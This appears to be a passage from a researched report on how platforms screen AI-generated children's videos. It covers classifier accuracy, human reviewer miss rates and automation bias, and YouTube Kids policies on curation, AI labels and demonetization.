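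A platform could use such a program to decide which new channels to monitor, but not which to ban. If 50 of every 1,000 new channels were disturbing and the program were equally accurate on disturbing and harmless channels, it would flag about 39 of the disturbing ones and 209 of the harmless ones. Gkolemi and colleagues therefore suggest using it to rank channels for human moderators.

The clues may also be less reliable now. The channels date from the Elsagate years, and an uploader can now have a language model write a cheerful description. The upload rate is harder to disguise, since few people could make 50 cartoons a day by hand, but it is only evidence of how a channel works and doesn't measure whether its videos are safe.

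Xue, Nishimine and colleagues (2025), in *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms*, looked for signs of unsafe content in the picture and sound of videos. They analysed 4,492 short videos that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had recommended in spring 2023 to accounts posing as 8- and 16-year-olds. Human coders had marked videos as problematic for under-13s, mentally distressing or aimed at children. The unsafe videos tended to be darker and less colourful, with fewer happy faces. Among the 719 videos aimed at children, the unsafe ones had faster music.

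Of those 719 videos, 36 percent counted as unsafe, but one coder's objection was enough for a video to count. Xue and colleagues also trained a program to predict the coders' ratings from features such as brightness, tempo and facial expressions, and its error was close to zero. Brightness and tempo are unlikely to predict people's opinions so exactly, and programs usually do that well only on videos they were trained on.

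AI-generated videos for toddlers would mostly escape such a check. They are typically bright, colourful and full of smiling faces, even when the children on screen are walking in traffic. A gentle bedtime story set at night, however, would look suspicious.

### Faults that screening finds hardest

Software could easily catch some false lessons by comparing a video's transcript with its on-screen text. That would be enough to find the misspelt captions in the song about the 50 states. ByteDance's decision model already receives both, but its instructions cover only inappropriate, disruptive or harmful content, not mismatches between the two. A platform could add a spelling check for children's videos fairly cheaply. Checking whether a statement is true is harder, because children's programmes include false statements on purpose. A cow that quacks may be a mistake or a joke that the next verse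 corrects.

In other videos, every frame looks acceptable but the changes between frames are wrong. A seatbelt disappears after a cut, or a car moves backwards down a busy street. A program that describes frames one at a time will miss these errors. Giving a model the whole video doesn't necessarily help. Saffari and Pierri found that Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people slightly less often when given the full video than when given eight frames and the text, and the full video cost twice as much. The two methods also disagreed with each other on many videos, even though they used the same model.

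Screening programs learn from past violations, so they have trouble with new trends. UNIVID has a module that can learn a new trend from fewer than 50 examples. In a simulation on one trend, dangerous behaviour in schools, it caught 86.7 percent of the videos, compared with 56.7 percent for a version without UNIVID's stored analysis of each video. Someone still has to find those first examples and can't rely on toddlers to report them.

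Uploaders can also post another version of a rejected video. If a screening program misses 20 percent of harmful videos and its results for each version are independent, an uploader who posts ten versions has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one through. Results for near-copies aren't independent, and a program that checks for past violations should recognise most of them. It will have more trouble when the uploader keeps the script but generates new characters and a new setting, as happened in China when the banned stories about fruit came back with fast food as the main characters.

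## How often human reviewers miss harmful material

Screening software leaves doubtful cases to human reviewers, and parents trust those reviewers a good deal. NC State's *How Parents and Kids Really Feel About AI-Generated Images in Children's Books* reports that most parents in a study would accept AI-generated pictures in a children's story if a person had written the text and experts such as educators or librarians had reviewed the pictures. Parents and children also worried that errors in the pictures might encourage unsafe behaviour.

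Nobody seems to know how often human reviewers miss harmful material in children's media. No published study appears to have given reviewers a set of children's videos, songs or stories, AI-generated or not, that included a known number of harmful ones, and counted how many of the harmful ones they approved. Researchers have measured miss rates in airport security, cancer screening and laboratory puzzles, but those rates apply only partly to people reviewing children's media.

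### The nearest studies of children's media

*AI-Assisted Social Story Intervention for Special Education* (2026) comes closest to a pre-release check. Social Stories are short stories that prepare autistic children for particular situations. Two practitioners, each with two to five years' experience with neurodiverse people, reviewed 21 illustrated AI-generated stories, along with the situation each story was meant to address. They found most of the stories well organised and supportive, but some only partly served their purpose. The stories contained no planted faults, so the review can't show what both practitioners overlooked.

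*eaSEL* (2025) gives a small example of dangerous material being missed. People judged conversation topics that GPT-4 had written for parents and children to discuss after a video, and one judge called a suggestion very dangerous. The danger came from the video itself, though every video in the collection was tagged as suitable for children aged five to eight. The study did not count such cases.

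The three child-education experts who labelled the CAVSR collection of AI-generated videos worked under much better conditions than a platform's reviewers. Mi and colleagues first trained them on a shared guideline, and the experts could discuss their disagreements. This is a good way to produce reference labels, but a lone reviewer with a long queue would presumably do worse. The annotators in the 2019 Elsagate study reached an agreement score of only 0.60.

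### Rare faults are easier to miss

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for forbidden objects in simulated baggage scans, and varied how often the objects appeared. Volunteers missed far more of them when they were rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The table compares this result, as reported in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, with two later ones. One comes from a luggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, and the other from a letter search in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026).

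| Task | Reviewers | How often the target appeared | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated baggage scans | Volunteers | 50% of scans | 7% |
| Simulated baggage scans | Volunteers | 1% of scans | 30% |
| Luggage game | Players | More than 1% of the time, for each item | 8% |
| Luggage game | Players | Less than 0.15% of the time, for each item | 73% |
| One letter hidden among similar ones | 32 students | 10% of screens, for each of two letters | 32% |

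Does rarity make people worse at seeing, or just quicker to decide that nothing is there? Psychologists answer this with two measures. Sensitivity (d′) is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion (c) is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. Both depend on the hit rate H, the share of targets the person finds, and the false alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

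c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)),

where z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Take a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.5. When harmful videos are common, this reviewer might catch 93 percent of them and wrongly flag 15 percent of the acceptable ones. When harmful videos are rare, the same reviewer might catch 70 percent and wrongly flag 2.4 percent. Sensitivity is 2.5 in both cases, but the criterion has moved from about −0.2 to 0.7.

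*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity shifted the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but made no reliable difference to sensitivity. A reviewer who has drifted towards approving everything can therefore recover, but will then flag more harmless cartoons.

Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in performance between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport security officers). *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners. The screeners' figure comes from undercover tests in which people deliberately hid the items, so it is a poor guide to how often reviewers would miss a fault in a cartoon.

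The laboratory figures may overstate the problem. In many experiments, participants learn after every picture whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback makes the effect larger, probably because it keeps reminding people how rare targets are. Moderators seldom get such feedback. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which suggests that journals may have passed over weaker results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

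Without feedback, people who sort things into categories can drift the other way, including milder examples as clear ones become rare. A reviewer who hasn't seen a frightening video all week might start rejecting a cartoon wolf. So reviewers may grow too lenient about faults they have to spot, such as an extra arm, and too strict about faults of degree, such as scariness.

Screening software changes how often reviewers see harmful videos. Of the 1,000 videos in the first section's example, the program flagged 135 and passed 865. Nearly one in three of the flagged videos is harmful, so the low-prevalence effect should be weak for the people reviewing them. Only about one in 87 of the passed videos is harmful, so someone spot-checking those is likely to miss some harmful videos that no other check will catch.

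Players of the luggage game had to look for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found the common ones easily but missed nearly three-quarters of the 30 rarest. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection closely followed the logarithm of each item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. Children's videos also contain many kinds of fault. If 5 percent of videos had a fault and the faults were spread evenly over CAVSR's 26 labels, each kind would appear in about 0.2 percent of videos, close to the frequency of the rarest items in the game. The faults aren't spread evenly, so reviewers would get plenty of practice spotting malformed bodies but very little spotting a baby eating honey.

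### Extra arms, missing seatbelts and false lessons

A horse with an extra arm is much like a target in these experiments, because it is on the screen and anyone who looks at it properly will know that it is wrong. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) reviews cases in which people look straight at something plainly visible, such as a typing error or a cyclist at a junction, and still fail to notice it.

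A missing seatbelt is harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about lawyers who check AI-written documents. A lawyer can look up an invented citation, but nothing in the document points to a case that the software left out, so finding it means doing the research again. Reviewers of children's media are better off because they can know in advance what is likely to be missing. A form can remind them to check that everyone in a moving vehicle is wearing a seatbelt, but it helps only with omissions that its writers anticipated.

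Whether reviewers catch a false lesson depends on what they know. A reviewer who has never heard of infant botulism will approve a scene in which a baby eats honey, even after watching it attentively twice. The low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things that rarely appear, has little to do with that mistake. Choosing reviewers who know about young children, or giving reviewers a list of hazards, would probably help more than any method of keeping them alert.

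In video, harmful details can also disappear before a reviewer notices them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that mammograms and baggage scans stay on the screen until the person moves on, whereas older experiments on alertness used brief signals. Reviewing a cartoon is more like those experiments, since a character's seatbelt can vanish for two seconds while the reviewer is filling in the form. The reviewer can rewind, but has no reason to without suspecting something. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* extends the effect to moving displays. It attributes the misses there to how strongly an item must stand out before people attend to it, whereas earlier accounts attributed the effect to people ending the search too soon.

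### Long sessions and wandering attention

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth began research on tired watchers in the 1940s, when he had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest didn't show this decline, which is still the best-known argument for short shifts.

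In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had sixty people each search 1,420 screens of coloured letters for a T, which appeared on 10 percent of the screens for some people and 50 percent for others. After a quarter of the screens, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

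The finding is new and relies on people's own reports of what they were thinking. If it holds up, it matters a great deal for reviewing channels that post 50 similar nursery rhymes a day, because a queue of such videos is about as dull as a screen of letters. Mixing channels, lengths and styles within a shift would then be a simple precaution, though nobody seems to have tested it on moderators.

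Evidence from real work is more reassuring. In English breast screening, two readers usually look at the same batch of mammograms. In a trial published in 2016, some second readers went through the batch in reverse order, so that if both readers tired, they would do so on different women's mammograms. Among about 1.2 million women, reversing the order made no detectable difference to the number of cancers found. Trained readers who work in batches may not lose attention as volunteers do. But a moderator watching one children's song after another may find it harder to care than a reader looking for cancer.

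### How often moderators are wrong or disagree

Platforms publish very little about their moderators' accuracy, and almost nothing about their accuracy on children's videos. In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company's review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content. That figure includes both harmful posts left up and acceptable posts taken down, so it isn't a miss rate, and it covers only posts that Facebook had already chosen for review.

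Researchers more often measure whether reviewers agree with one another than how much harmful material they miss. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026), 50 people judged whether 790 pieces of AI-generated video should be withheld from viewers. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers checked AI-generated product advertisements scene by scene, with software findings on the screen. The table shows how much the reviewers agreed beyond chance.

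| What people judged | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Whether to withhold a piece of AI video | 0.86 |
| Which scenes of an AI-made advert to replace | 0.80 |
| What type of harm a piece of AI video showed | 0.79 |
| Whether the product looked right | 0.61 |
| Whether the script had a problem | 0.26 |
| Whether the captions were well placed | 0.11 |

Reviewers agreed when they were looking for something definite and visible, but hardly agreed at all about scripts. The researchers chose 150 videos that a program had marked as harmful and 150 that it had marked as harmless, so there may have been few borderline cases, which would have raised the highest agreement figure. The reviewers of the adverts saw the same software findings, which may have pushed them towards the same answers.

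Many of the faults in AI-generated children's videos are script faults, such as a wrong lesson or a story that makes no sense, so platforms should expect reviewers to disagree about those. When kappa, a measure of agreement between reviewers, is low, whether a video passes depends heavily on who reviews it. More precise rules should help. For example, a platform could ask reviewers whether a song gives the right meaning for each traffic light, which has a definite answer, instead of whether the script has a problem, which is more a matter of opinion.

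Reviewers can also agree because they missed the same thing. In Levi and colleagues' Zefr test of moderation for advertisers, professional reviewers labelled 1,500 videos and a senior colleague checked a large sample of their work, but the reviewers watched at most the first 60 seconds of each video. Two careful reviewers could therefore agree that a video was safe when it had a dangerous scene in the second minute.

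### Seeing the software's verdict first

A reviewer who sees a program's verdict before watching a video may simply adopt it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 were all right, which built up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

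| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists rated mammograms correctly less than half the time when the program's suggestion was wrong. They were using a scale, so some errors may have been small. But the result should worry anyone who plans to have a junior moderator confirm a program's decisions.

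Wrongly rating a children's video "acceptable" is the serious mistake, and the advert study gives a rough idea of how often this kind of mistake happens. In scenes that more than one reviewer had seen, reviewers marked 289 product problems, of which the program had flagged 260 and missed 29. Only one reviewer marked the problem in 30 of the 260 flagged cases, compared with 26 of the 29 missed cases.

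Those counts allow an estimate of how many problems a single reviewer catches. If two reviewers work independently and each notices a problem with probability q, then among the problems that at least one of them notices, the share that only one notices is

2 × (1 − q) / (2 − q).

That share was 90 percent for the unflagged problems, which gives a q of about 0.19, and 12 percent for the flagged ones, which gives about 0.94. Each reviewer therefore caught more than nine in ten of the problems the software had flagged and perhaps one in five of those it hadn't. The true figure for unflagged problems might be higher, because some of the 29 were probably one person's mistake or matter of taste, or lower, because some scenes had three reviewers. The software may also have missed mainly subtle problems, which are harder for anyone to find. Still, this is the best available evidence on people checking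 AI-made video, and it suggests that reviewers do little to make up for what software misses.

In the advert project, the designers dealt with this by setting the program to flag too much. About half its flags were right, and a reviewer could reject a false one with a click. With a stricter setting, 71 percent of flags would have been right, but the program would have caught only 15 of 29 defective scenes. The designers also made reviewers answer every question on the form, even where the program had found nothing. If the form had skipped the script question whenever the program found no script problem, the question would have been missing from 60 of the 88 reviews in which people marked one. That is a good argument for a fixed checklist, although these figures measure how many problems the question brought up, not how much safer the adverts became.

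People who use AI every day also check it incompletely. In a survey reported in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians said they verified, on average, about 70 percent of the text that AI drafted for them, although most had seen it make clinically relevant errors. They tended to check less if they trusted the AI more, and to check more if they had seen its errors. Clinicians may skim safe passages on purpose, which the survey couldn't distinguish from carelessness. Reviewers of children's videos can't sensibly skim, because errors sometimes appear in the middle of an otherwise normal song.

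Warning people beforehand that an AI might make mistakes helps somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93 percent of participants who were warned later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6 percent of the others. The gain in caught errors could be smaller, because catching a particular error is harder than noticing that a system makes them.

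Platforms could also hide the program's score until the reviewer has given an answer. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* explains that a precise figure such as 87 percent looks authoritative and can anchor a judgement before the reviewer has examined the item. But the flags helped the advert reviewers a lot, and hiding everything would lose that benefit. A reasonable compromise is for the reviewer to watch the video and answer first, then see the flags and add any further faults. Platforms could also use the first answers to measure the program's accuracy, because its flags wouldn't have influenced them.

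Some proposed rules, such as Fairplay's demand that YouTube Kids exclude AI-generated videos, would need reviewers to recognise AI video. In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers on deepfakes and found that people identified them correctly about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Most of those fakes imitated real people, and AI cartoons may be easier or harder to spot. This matters less for rules about content, because a cartoon of a baby eating honey is harmful whether it was made by AI or drawn by hand.

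### Planted faults

Since 2005, psychologists have tried many ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most have failed. Becker and colleagues list several of them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes the bursts in the last row.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Showing people which areas they hadn't looked at | No improvement |
| Making people wait before answering | Effect remained |
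| Showing each picture in two halves | Effect remained |
| Filming people as they searched | Better detection overall, but rare targets still suffered |
| Asking which item looks most like the target | Effect vanished, but every picture then yields a suspect |
| Asking next whether that suspect is really a target | Effect returned |
| Adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback | Fewer misses, more false alarms |

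Airports use a version of the last idea. Software inserts a fake gun or explosive into the scan of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training.

In an eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues, students searched for letters, and their detection of real targets rose from 68.0 to 75.6 percent when the researchers scattered planted ones among them. That cut misses by about a quarter, with no significant rise in false alarms. The students' eyes went sooner to letters that resembled the ones planted most often, though they didn't examine more of the letters. In another experiment, students searched for two different letters while the researchers planted only one of them, and detection of the other didn't improve.

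This is a serious limitation for reviewing children's videos. If a platform plants clips of children without seatbelts, its reviewers would probably get better at noticing missing seatbelts but not at noticing babies being fed honey. The platform would have to plant every kind of fault it cares about and keep adding new ones. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted clips, for example if the platform reused clips from last year's scandals.

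*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) was less encouraging. It compared planted targets with the Australian practice of having two people read every scan. Pairs of volunteers searched for a letter or a fuzzy circle that appeared in 4 percent of images. With planted targets, only one person read each real image, and the pair used the time saved to read extra images that always contained a target, which raised the overall rate to 44 percent. When searching for the more realistic circles, people found more targets this way but also raised more false alarms, so their underlying ability hadn't clearly improved. Chen and Howe had hoped to arrange a clinical trial but decided against recommending one. The workloads also weren't quite equal. In the letter searches, people took an average of 22.8 seconds to call an image clear with planted targets, compared with 13.5 seconds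 under double reading.

Planted faults are still useful for measuring how much reviewers miss, because a platform that knows which videos are bad can count how many its reviewers approve. If a reviewer approves 12 of 60 planted videos, the estimated miss rate is 20 percent, with a likely range of about 12 to 32 percent. A platform could calculate and publish this rate separately for dangerous acts, malformed bodies and false lessons. It would have to make sure that no planted video reached a child.

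### Second readers

Two reviewers should miss fewer harmful videos than one, but how many fewer depends on how often they miss the same ones. If each reviewer misses 20 percent of harmful videos and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 4 percent. If the second reviewer catches half of what the first missed, 10 percent gets past both.

Results conflict on whether people tend to miss the same targets or miss them at random. Chen and Howe cite earlier experiments in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets, and Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double reading as inconclusive. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, say that people searching for a T among Ls reliably miss 5 to 10 percent of the Ts, and cite research in which those errors were largely random. In that research, missing a target once didn't make a person more likely to miss it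 when they saw the same display again. If that is typical, even a single reviewer would miss far less by watching twice.

Whether a second reviewer helps with children's videos probably depends on the fault. A second reviewer should catch many extra arms and vanishing seatbelts, because many of those misses come from a moment's distraction. Two reviewers with the same training will have the same gaps in knowledge, so a second moderator will catch few additional errors about honey, elderberries or the spelling of state names. It would make more sense for the second reviewer to be someone with different knowledge, such as a nursery teacher. Platforms could also have one person watch the pictures and another listen to the words.

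In the advert study, acting on any single reviewer's objection would have caught all 29 of the unflagged problems, while requiring two objections would have missed 26. Some of those objections were presumably mistaken. BreastScreen Victoria, an Australian breast screening programme, sends disagreements to a third radiologist, which limits false alarms, but the third radiologist might also miss the problem.

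### The cost to reviewers

People who review harmful material for a living can become ill from it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health, including by causing post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In 2024, lawyers for former Facebook moderators in Kenya filed medical reports in which a psychiatrist diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 of them. Those moderators were suing over their treatment and had volunteered for assessment, so the reports don't show how common PTSD is among moderators in general.

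Reviewers of AI cartoons would mostly see bad spelling and odd-looking animals, which are dull but hardly traumatic. Some would also see fruit torn apart and children in sexual or violent scenes, and how often depends on which videos they are sent. In the example of 1,000 videos, one in 20 is harmful if reviewers watch everything, and nearly one in three if they watch only what the software flags. Reviewing only flagged videos makes reviewers more likely to catch the harmful ones, but they also spend more of their day watching them. A platform could remove the most extreme videos automatically and allow appeals, so that fewer people have to watch them.

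Some of the usual protections for reviewers also make harmful material harder to spot. Moderation tools often let reviewers blur the picture, turn it grey or mute the sound. A reviewer can still confirm that a video is gory with these features on, but they would hide a missing seatbelt, the colour of a traffic light or the line "green means right" from someone checking a nursery rhyme. Reviewers of children's media therefore need the full picture and sound, with shorter spells on the worst material as protection instead.

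## The decision to release, label, limit or withdraw

After software or a person has checked a video, the platform can do more than publish or delete it. YouTube can leave a video on its main site but keep it out of YouTube Kids. It can also label the video as AI-made, restrict it to adults, recommend it less or stop paying the uploader. Most of these measures do little to protect a toddler using a parent's phone. The child can't read a label, and an age restriction won't work because the account belongs to an adult.

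### How videos get into YouTube Kids

In *A decade of building for teens and families* (2026), YouTube calls YouTube Kids a "walled garden" with a curated library, and software does most of the curating. According to answers that YouTube published on 1 April 2026 and PPC Land summarised, the app draws on videos already on the main site, and automated filters examine each video's title, thumbnail and content. The filters exclude a video if its title contains swearing or its content has an adult theme. YouTube says it updates the filters "promptly" when an unsuitable trend appears on the main site, but it doesn't say how long that takes.

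Reviewers check samples of the filters' decisions, and engineers use the mistakes found to adjust the filters. Sampling is a good way to learn how well a filter works, but it removes very few harmful videos. If the app held a million videos and 1.2 percent were harmful, the leakage rate in the first section's example, reviewers who watched 1,000 at random would find about 12 of the 12,000 harmful ones. The rest would stay in the app until engineers improved the filter.

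How much human review a video gets depends on how the child comes across it. The table combines YouTube's guide for parents with its help page on how it selects videos.

| How the child finds the video | What selects it | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Home screen | Software, within categories such as shows and music | Some |
| Search | Software | None |
| Recommendations | Software, using what the child has watched and searched for | Not always |
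| Browsing with search turned off | YouTube's list of verified channels, plus anything the parent shares | Of the channel, though not necessarily of each video |
| "Approved content only" setting | The parent | By the parent, if the parent watches first |

The home screen is less closely checked than the first row suggests, because its categories also include recommended videos. YouTube tells parents that turning search off limits a child to verified channels, but it says in the same guide that recommendations continue with search off and draw on all the videos in the app. A parent can't easily tell which statement to rely on.

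YouTube acknowledges the main gap in its review in *A safer online experience for kids*, which tells parents that "not all videos have been manually reviewed" and that YouTube can't review them all. The claim that it can't is true of the main site but more debatable for the app, which YouTube says contains millions of videos. If one person can watch 18,500 five-minute videos a year, 54 people could watch a million. Five million would take about 270 people, a small fraction of the 10,000 content staff that Google promised in 2017. The library keeps growing, and reviewers would miss some faults, but YouTube could watch everything in the app if it were willing to offer fewer videos or spend more on review.

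### What the app's rules cover

YouTube's content policies set different rules for three age groups. The Preschool setting, for ages four and under, allows only cartoons without violence or scary content. The Younger setting, for ages five to eight, adds mild slapstick, and the Older setting, for ages nine to twelve, adds the non-graphic violence common in games. All three exclude videos with keyword-stuffed titles or mash-ups of unrelated children's themes, which were the main tactics of the Elsagate uploaders.

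These policies would keep a scene of a T-Rex at the nursery window out of the Preschool setting. They are less useful against a scene of a baby eating honey, since the section on dangerous content covers stunts, craft tools, alcohol and tobacco. They also do not mention seatbelts, though a reviewer might reasonably object to children walking in traffic.

*Best Practices For Kids & Family Content*, YouTube's advice to creators, covers more of the careless faults. It lists six signs of low quality that YouTube developed with child-development specialists. One is a "deceptively educational" video, which promises to teach colours or numbers but consists of mindless repetition, and may contain false information. That describes "Vroom Vroom! Car Ride Song", with its "green means right", and the misspelt song about the 50 states. Another sign is a video that makes no sense, which YouTube says sometimes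 results from mass production or automatic generation.

So YouTube has a written standard for the errors that Ofcom's code leaves out. A broadcaster's editor would send back an episode that failed it, whereas YouTube mostly uses the standard to decide which videos to recommend. Since late 2021, it has also used the standard to decide which children's channels may earn advertising money. Of the videos that fail, only those that put children's characters in violent or sexual situations are likely to break the site-wide rules as well, and YouTube can delete those and penalise the channels.

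### Letting parents choose every video

"Approved content only" is an allowlist. The parent handpicks what the child can watch, the app turns off search, and recommendations come only from the approved material. A child with this setting would see nothing new even if Jo Jo Funland doubled its output.

The parent has to review the videos, but a small list may be enough for a toddler who likes the same song every morning. Watching 30 five-minute videos takes two and a half hours. Approving whole channels is quicker but less protective, because nobody has seen the channel's future videos. YouTube's own list of verified channels has the same weakness.

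Few parents are likely to do even two and a half hours of this work. Fewer than half of the 12- and 13-year-olds in the Chinese survey used their apps' Youth Mode, which only required switching it on. The setting also does nothing on the main YouTube app.

### Labels for AI-made videos

YouTube has labelled some AI-made videos since 2024. In *Our approach to responsible AI innovation*, which announced the plan, YouTube warned that creators who consistently failed to disclose their use of AI might have their videos removed or be suspended from the Partner Program. For videos made with other companies' AI tools, the labels depended on the uploader's honesty.

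In May 2026 YouTube began automatically labeling videos if the creator doesn't state whether they use AI and software detects significant photorealistic AI content, according to its post *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026). The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026) notes that the company did not specify its detection methods. YouTube also moved the label for realistic videos to a more visible place.

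| Kind of video | Must the creator disclose AI? | Does YouTube look for it? | Where the label appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, full-length | Yes | Yes | Directly below the player |
| Realistic, Short | Yes | Yes | On the video itself |
| Animated or clearly unrealistic | No | No | In the expanded description, if the creator chose to disclose |

Most AI-made children's videos, including the car song, are in the last row. If the song's makers had voluntarily disclosed their use of AI, a parent would have found the label only by opening the description. Fairplay's *Statement on YouTube's Pledge to Clearly Label AI Videos* (2026) made this objection the day after the announcement and added that research has found such disclosures ineffective for children.

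None of the new labels appeared in YouTube Kids. According to Creative Collaboration's *YouTube hardens AI policy but it includes a big exception* (2026), a reposted Mashable report, one of YouTube's reasons is that videos in the app have no descriptions to put a label in. That explains why cartoons have no label there, but not why realistic videos have none, since their label appears outside the description.

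The labels that YouTube was developing for the app don't appear to have arrived by early December 2026. The November version of YouTube's AI policy still puts the label for animated characters in the description. The main addition since May has been for music. McNeal (2026) reports in *Hate AI songs?* that in October YouTube Music began labelling songs made "primarily" with AI, and that the labels would extend to the main YouTube app. They may eventually identify some nursery rhymes with generated tunes and voices, whatever their pictures look like.

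Parents still can't use the labels to block AI videos. *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) reports that YouTube had no setting to filter them out in mid-November, and suggests switching off Shorts or installing a Chrome extension. The extension won't help a child who is watching on the television. YouTube has said that a label alone doesn't affect how it recommends a video or whether the video earns money, so labelling doesn't reduce how often toddlers see AI videos.

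### Knowing that a video is AI-made

YouTube can identify an AI-made video most confidently when the generator has left evidence in the file. One kind of evidence is provenance metadata, a record attached to the video that describes which tool made it and how people edited it. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The tool signs the record digitally so that other software can detect tampering. If the record shows that a video is entirely AI-made, YouTube makes the label permanent. But people can lose the record, deliberately or by accident, by recording the screen or saving the file in a program that discards metadata.

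A watermark is a pattern of tiny changes that the generator makes to a picture's pixels. People can't see it, but a matching detector can find it. Google does this with a system called SynthID. A watermark usually survives ordinary compression better than metadata does, but some freely downloadable generators don't add one, and an uploader who wants to hide the use of AI can pick one of those. Finding a watermark is therefore good evidence that a video is AI-made, but not finding one shows very little.

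Without either, software has to judge by how the video looks or sounds, and it makes mistakes. For example, *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music* (Kotzer, 2026) links to the case of a Neuralink patient with ALS, a disease that can take away speech, who speaks with an AI voice. YouTube stopped paying the patient for videos, then apologised and restored the money. YouTube lets creators correct a label they think is wrong unless it is highly confident that AI made the video. That seems fair to honest creators, though dishonest ones can also use this option.

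Even a perfect detector of AI-made video would not show whether a video was safe. Experienced human animators drew characters without seatbelts in early *Peppa Pig* episodes, and a studio can use AI to make a cartoon that editors then check frame by frame. Suppose 400 of 1,000 children's videos are AI-made, and 10 percent of those and 2 percent of the others break a rule against dangerous behaviour. A ban on AI-made videos would remove 40 of the 52 videos that break the rule, but it would also remove 360 that don't.

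| | Harmful | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 40 | 360 |
| Made without AI | 12 | 588 |

Banning all AI-made videos would remove 40 of the 52 harmful videos (a miss rate of 23 percent) and 360 of the 948 acceptable ones (a false alarm rate of 38 percent). That is a poor safety check for a general site, but it could still make sense in an app for toddlers, since nobody would have to judge each video. The ban works only if the app can recognise AI cartoons.

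YouTube's policy of admitting only a few AI channels to YouTube Kids is close to such a ban. To enforce it, YouTube has to know which other channels use AI, but neither the disclosure duty nor the automatic labelling covers cartoons. YouTube may have other ways of finding out, but the five channels reported by the Times had got into the app before anyone outside the company complained.

### Cutting off the money

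YouTube can also try to prevent harmful videos by removing the advertising money that motivates people to make them. If a thousand views earned a channel one dollar, Jo Jo Funland's 3.1 million views up to January 2026 would have brought in about $3,100, or 40 cents per video. The clip of dinosaurs chasing a baby, with nearly 21 million views, would have earned nearly $21,000. A hit like this can pay for thousands of failures, but it is worth much less without advertising money.

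YouTube tightened its rules on pay in July 2026. According to The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026), a channel can now lose its place in the Partner Program if it posts too many videos of these kinds:

- repetitive or template-based videos that differ little from one upload to the next
- off-putting or deliberately distressing videos, such as staged rescues of animals in danger
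- AI-generated personas that discuss sensitive subjects such as health, finance or law.

Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said that channels built around distressing videos can lose pay whether or not they use AI. The rule on repetition also applies with or without AI, so YouTube doesn't have to prove how someone made a cartoon. That rule also seems to cover channels that post 50 near-identical songs a day.

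The monetization rules target repetition and shock more than danger. A channel that posted two varied, cheerful cartoons a month could keep its income even if one of them showed a baby eating honey, which can cause botulism in infants. Demonetizing a channel also leaves its videos online, and a producer who earns money by selling tutorials to would-be producers might keep making them.

YouTube can go further and close a channel. Constantin reports that the 16 AI channels YouTube terminated in January 2026 had 35 million subscribers between them and averaged about 290 million views each, nearly a hundred times as many as Jo Jo Funland had. Removing the largest channels first makes sense if the aim is to reduce total views, but channels that spread a few hundred views over each of thousands of videos could go unnoticed for a long time. Tubefilter (2026) reports that such channels appear faster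 than YouTube can deal with them, as one would expect when they cost so little to set up.

The human creators who feel penalised by the crackdown told Constantin that YouTube's recommendations now favour hosts who appear on camera. YouTube has also tested a survey that asks viewers to rate how much a video feels like AI slop on a five-point scale. Critics reasonably doubt that viewers can judge this accurately, since people in the deepfake studies did little better than guessing. The survey is even less useful for toddlers' videos because toddlers can't fill it in.

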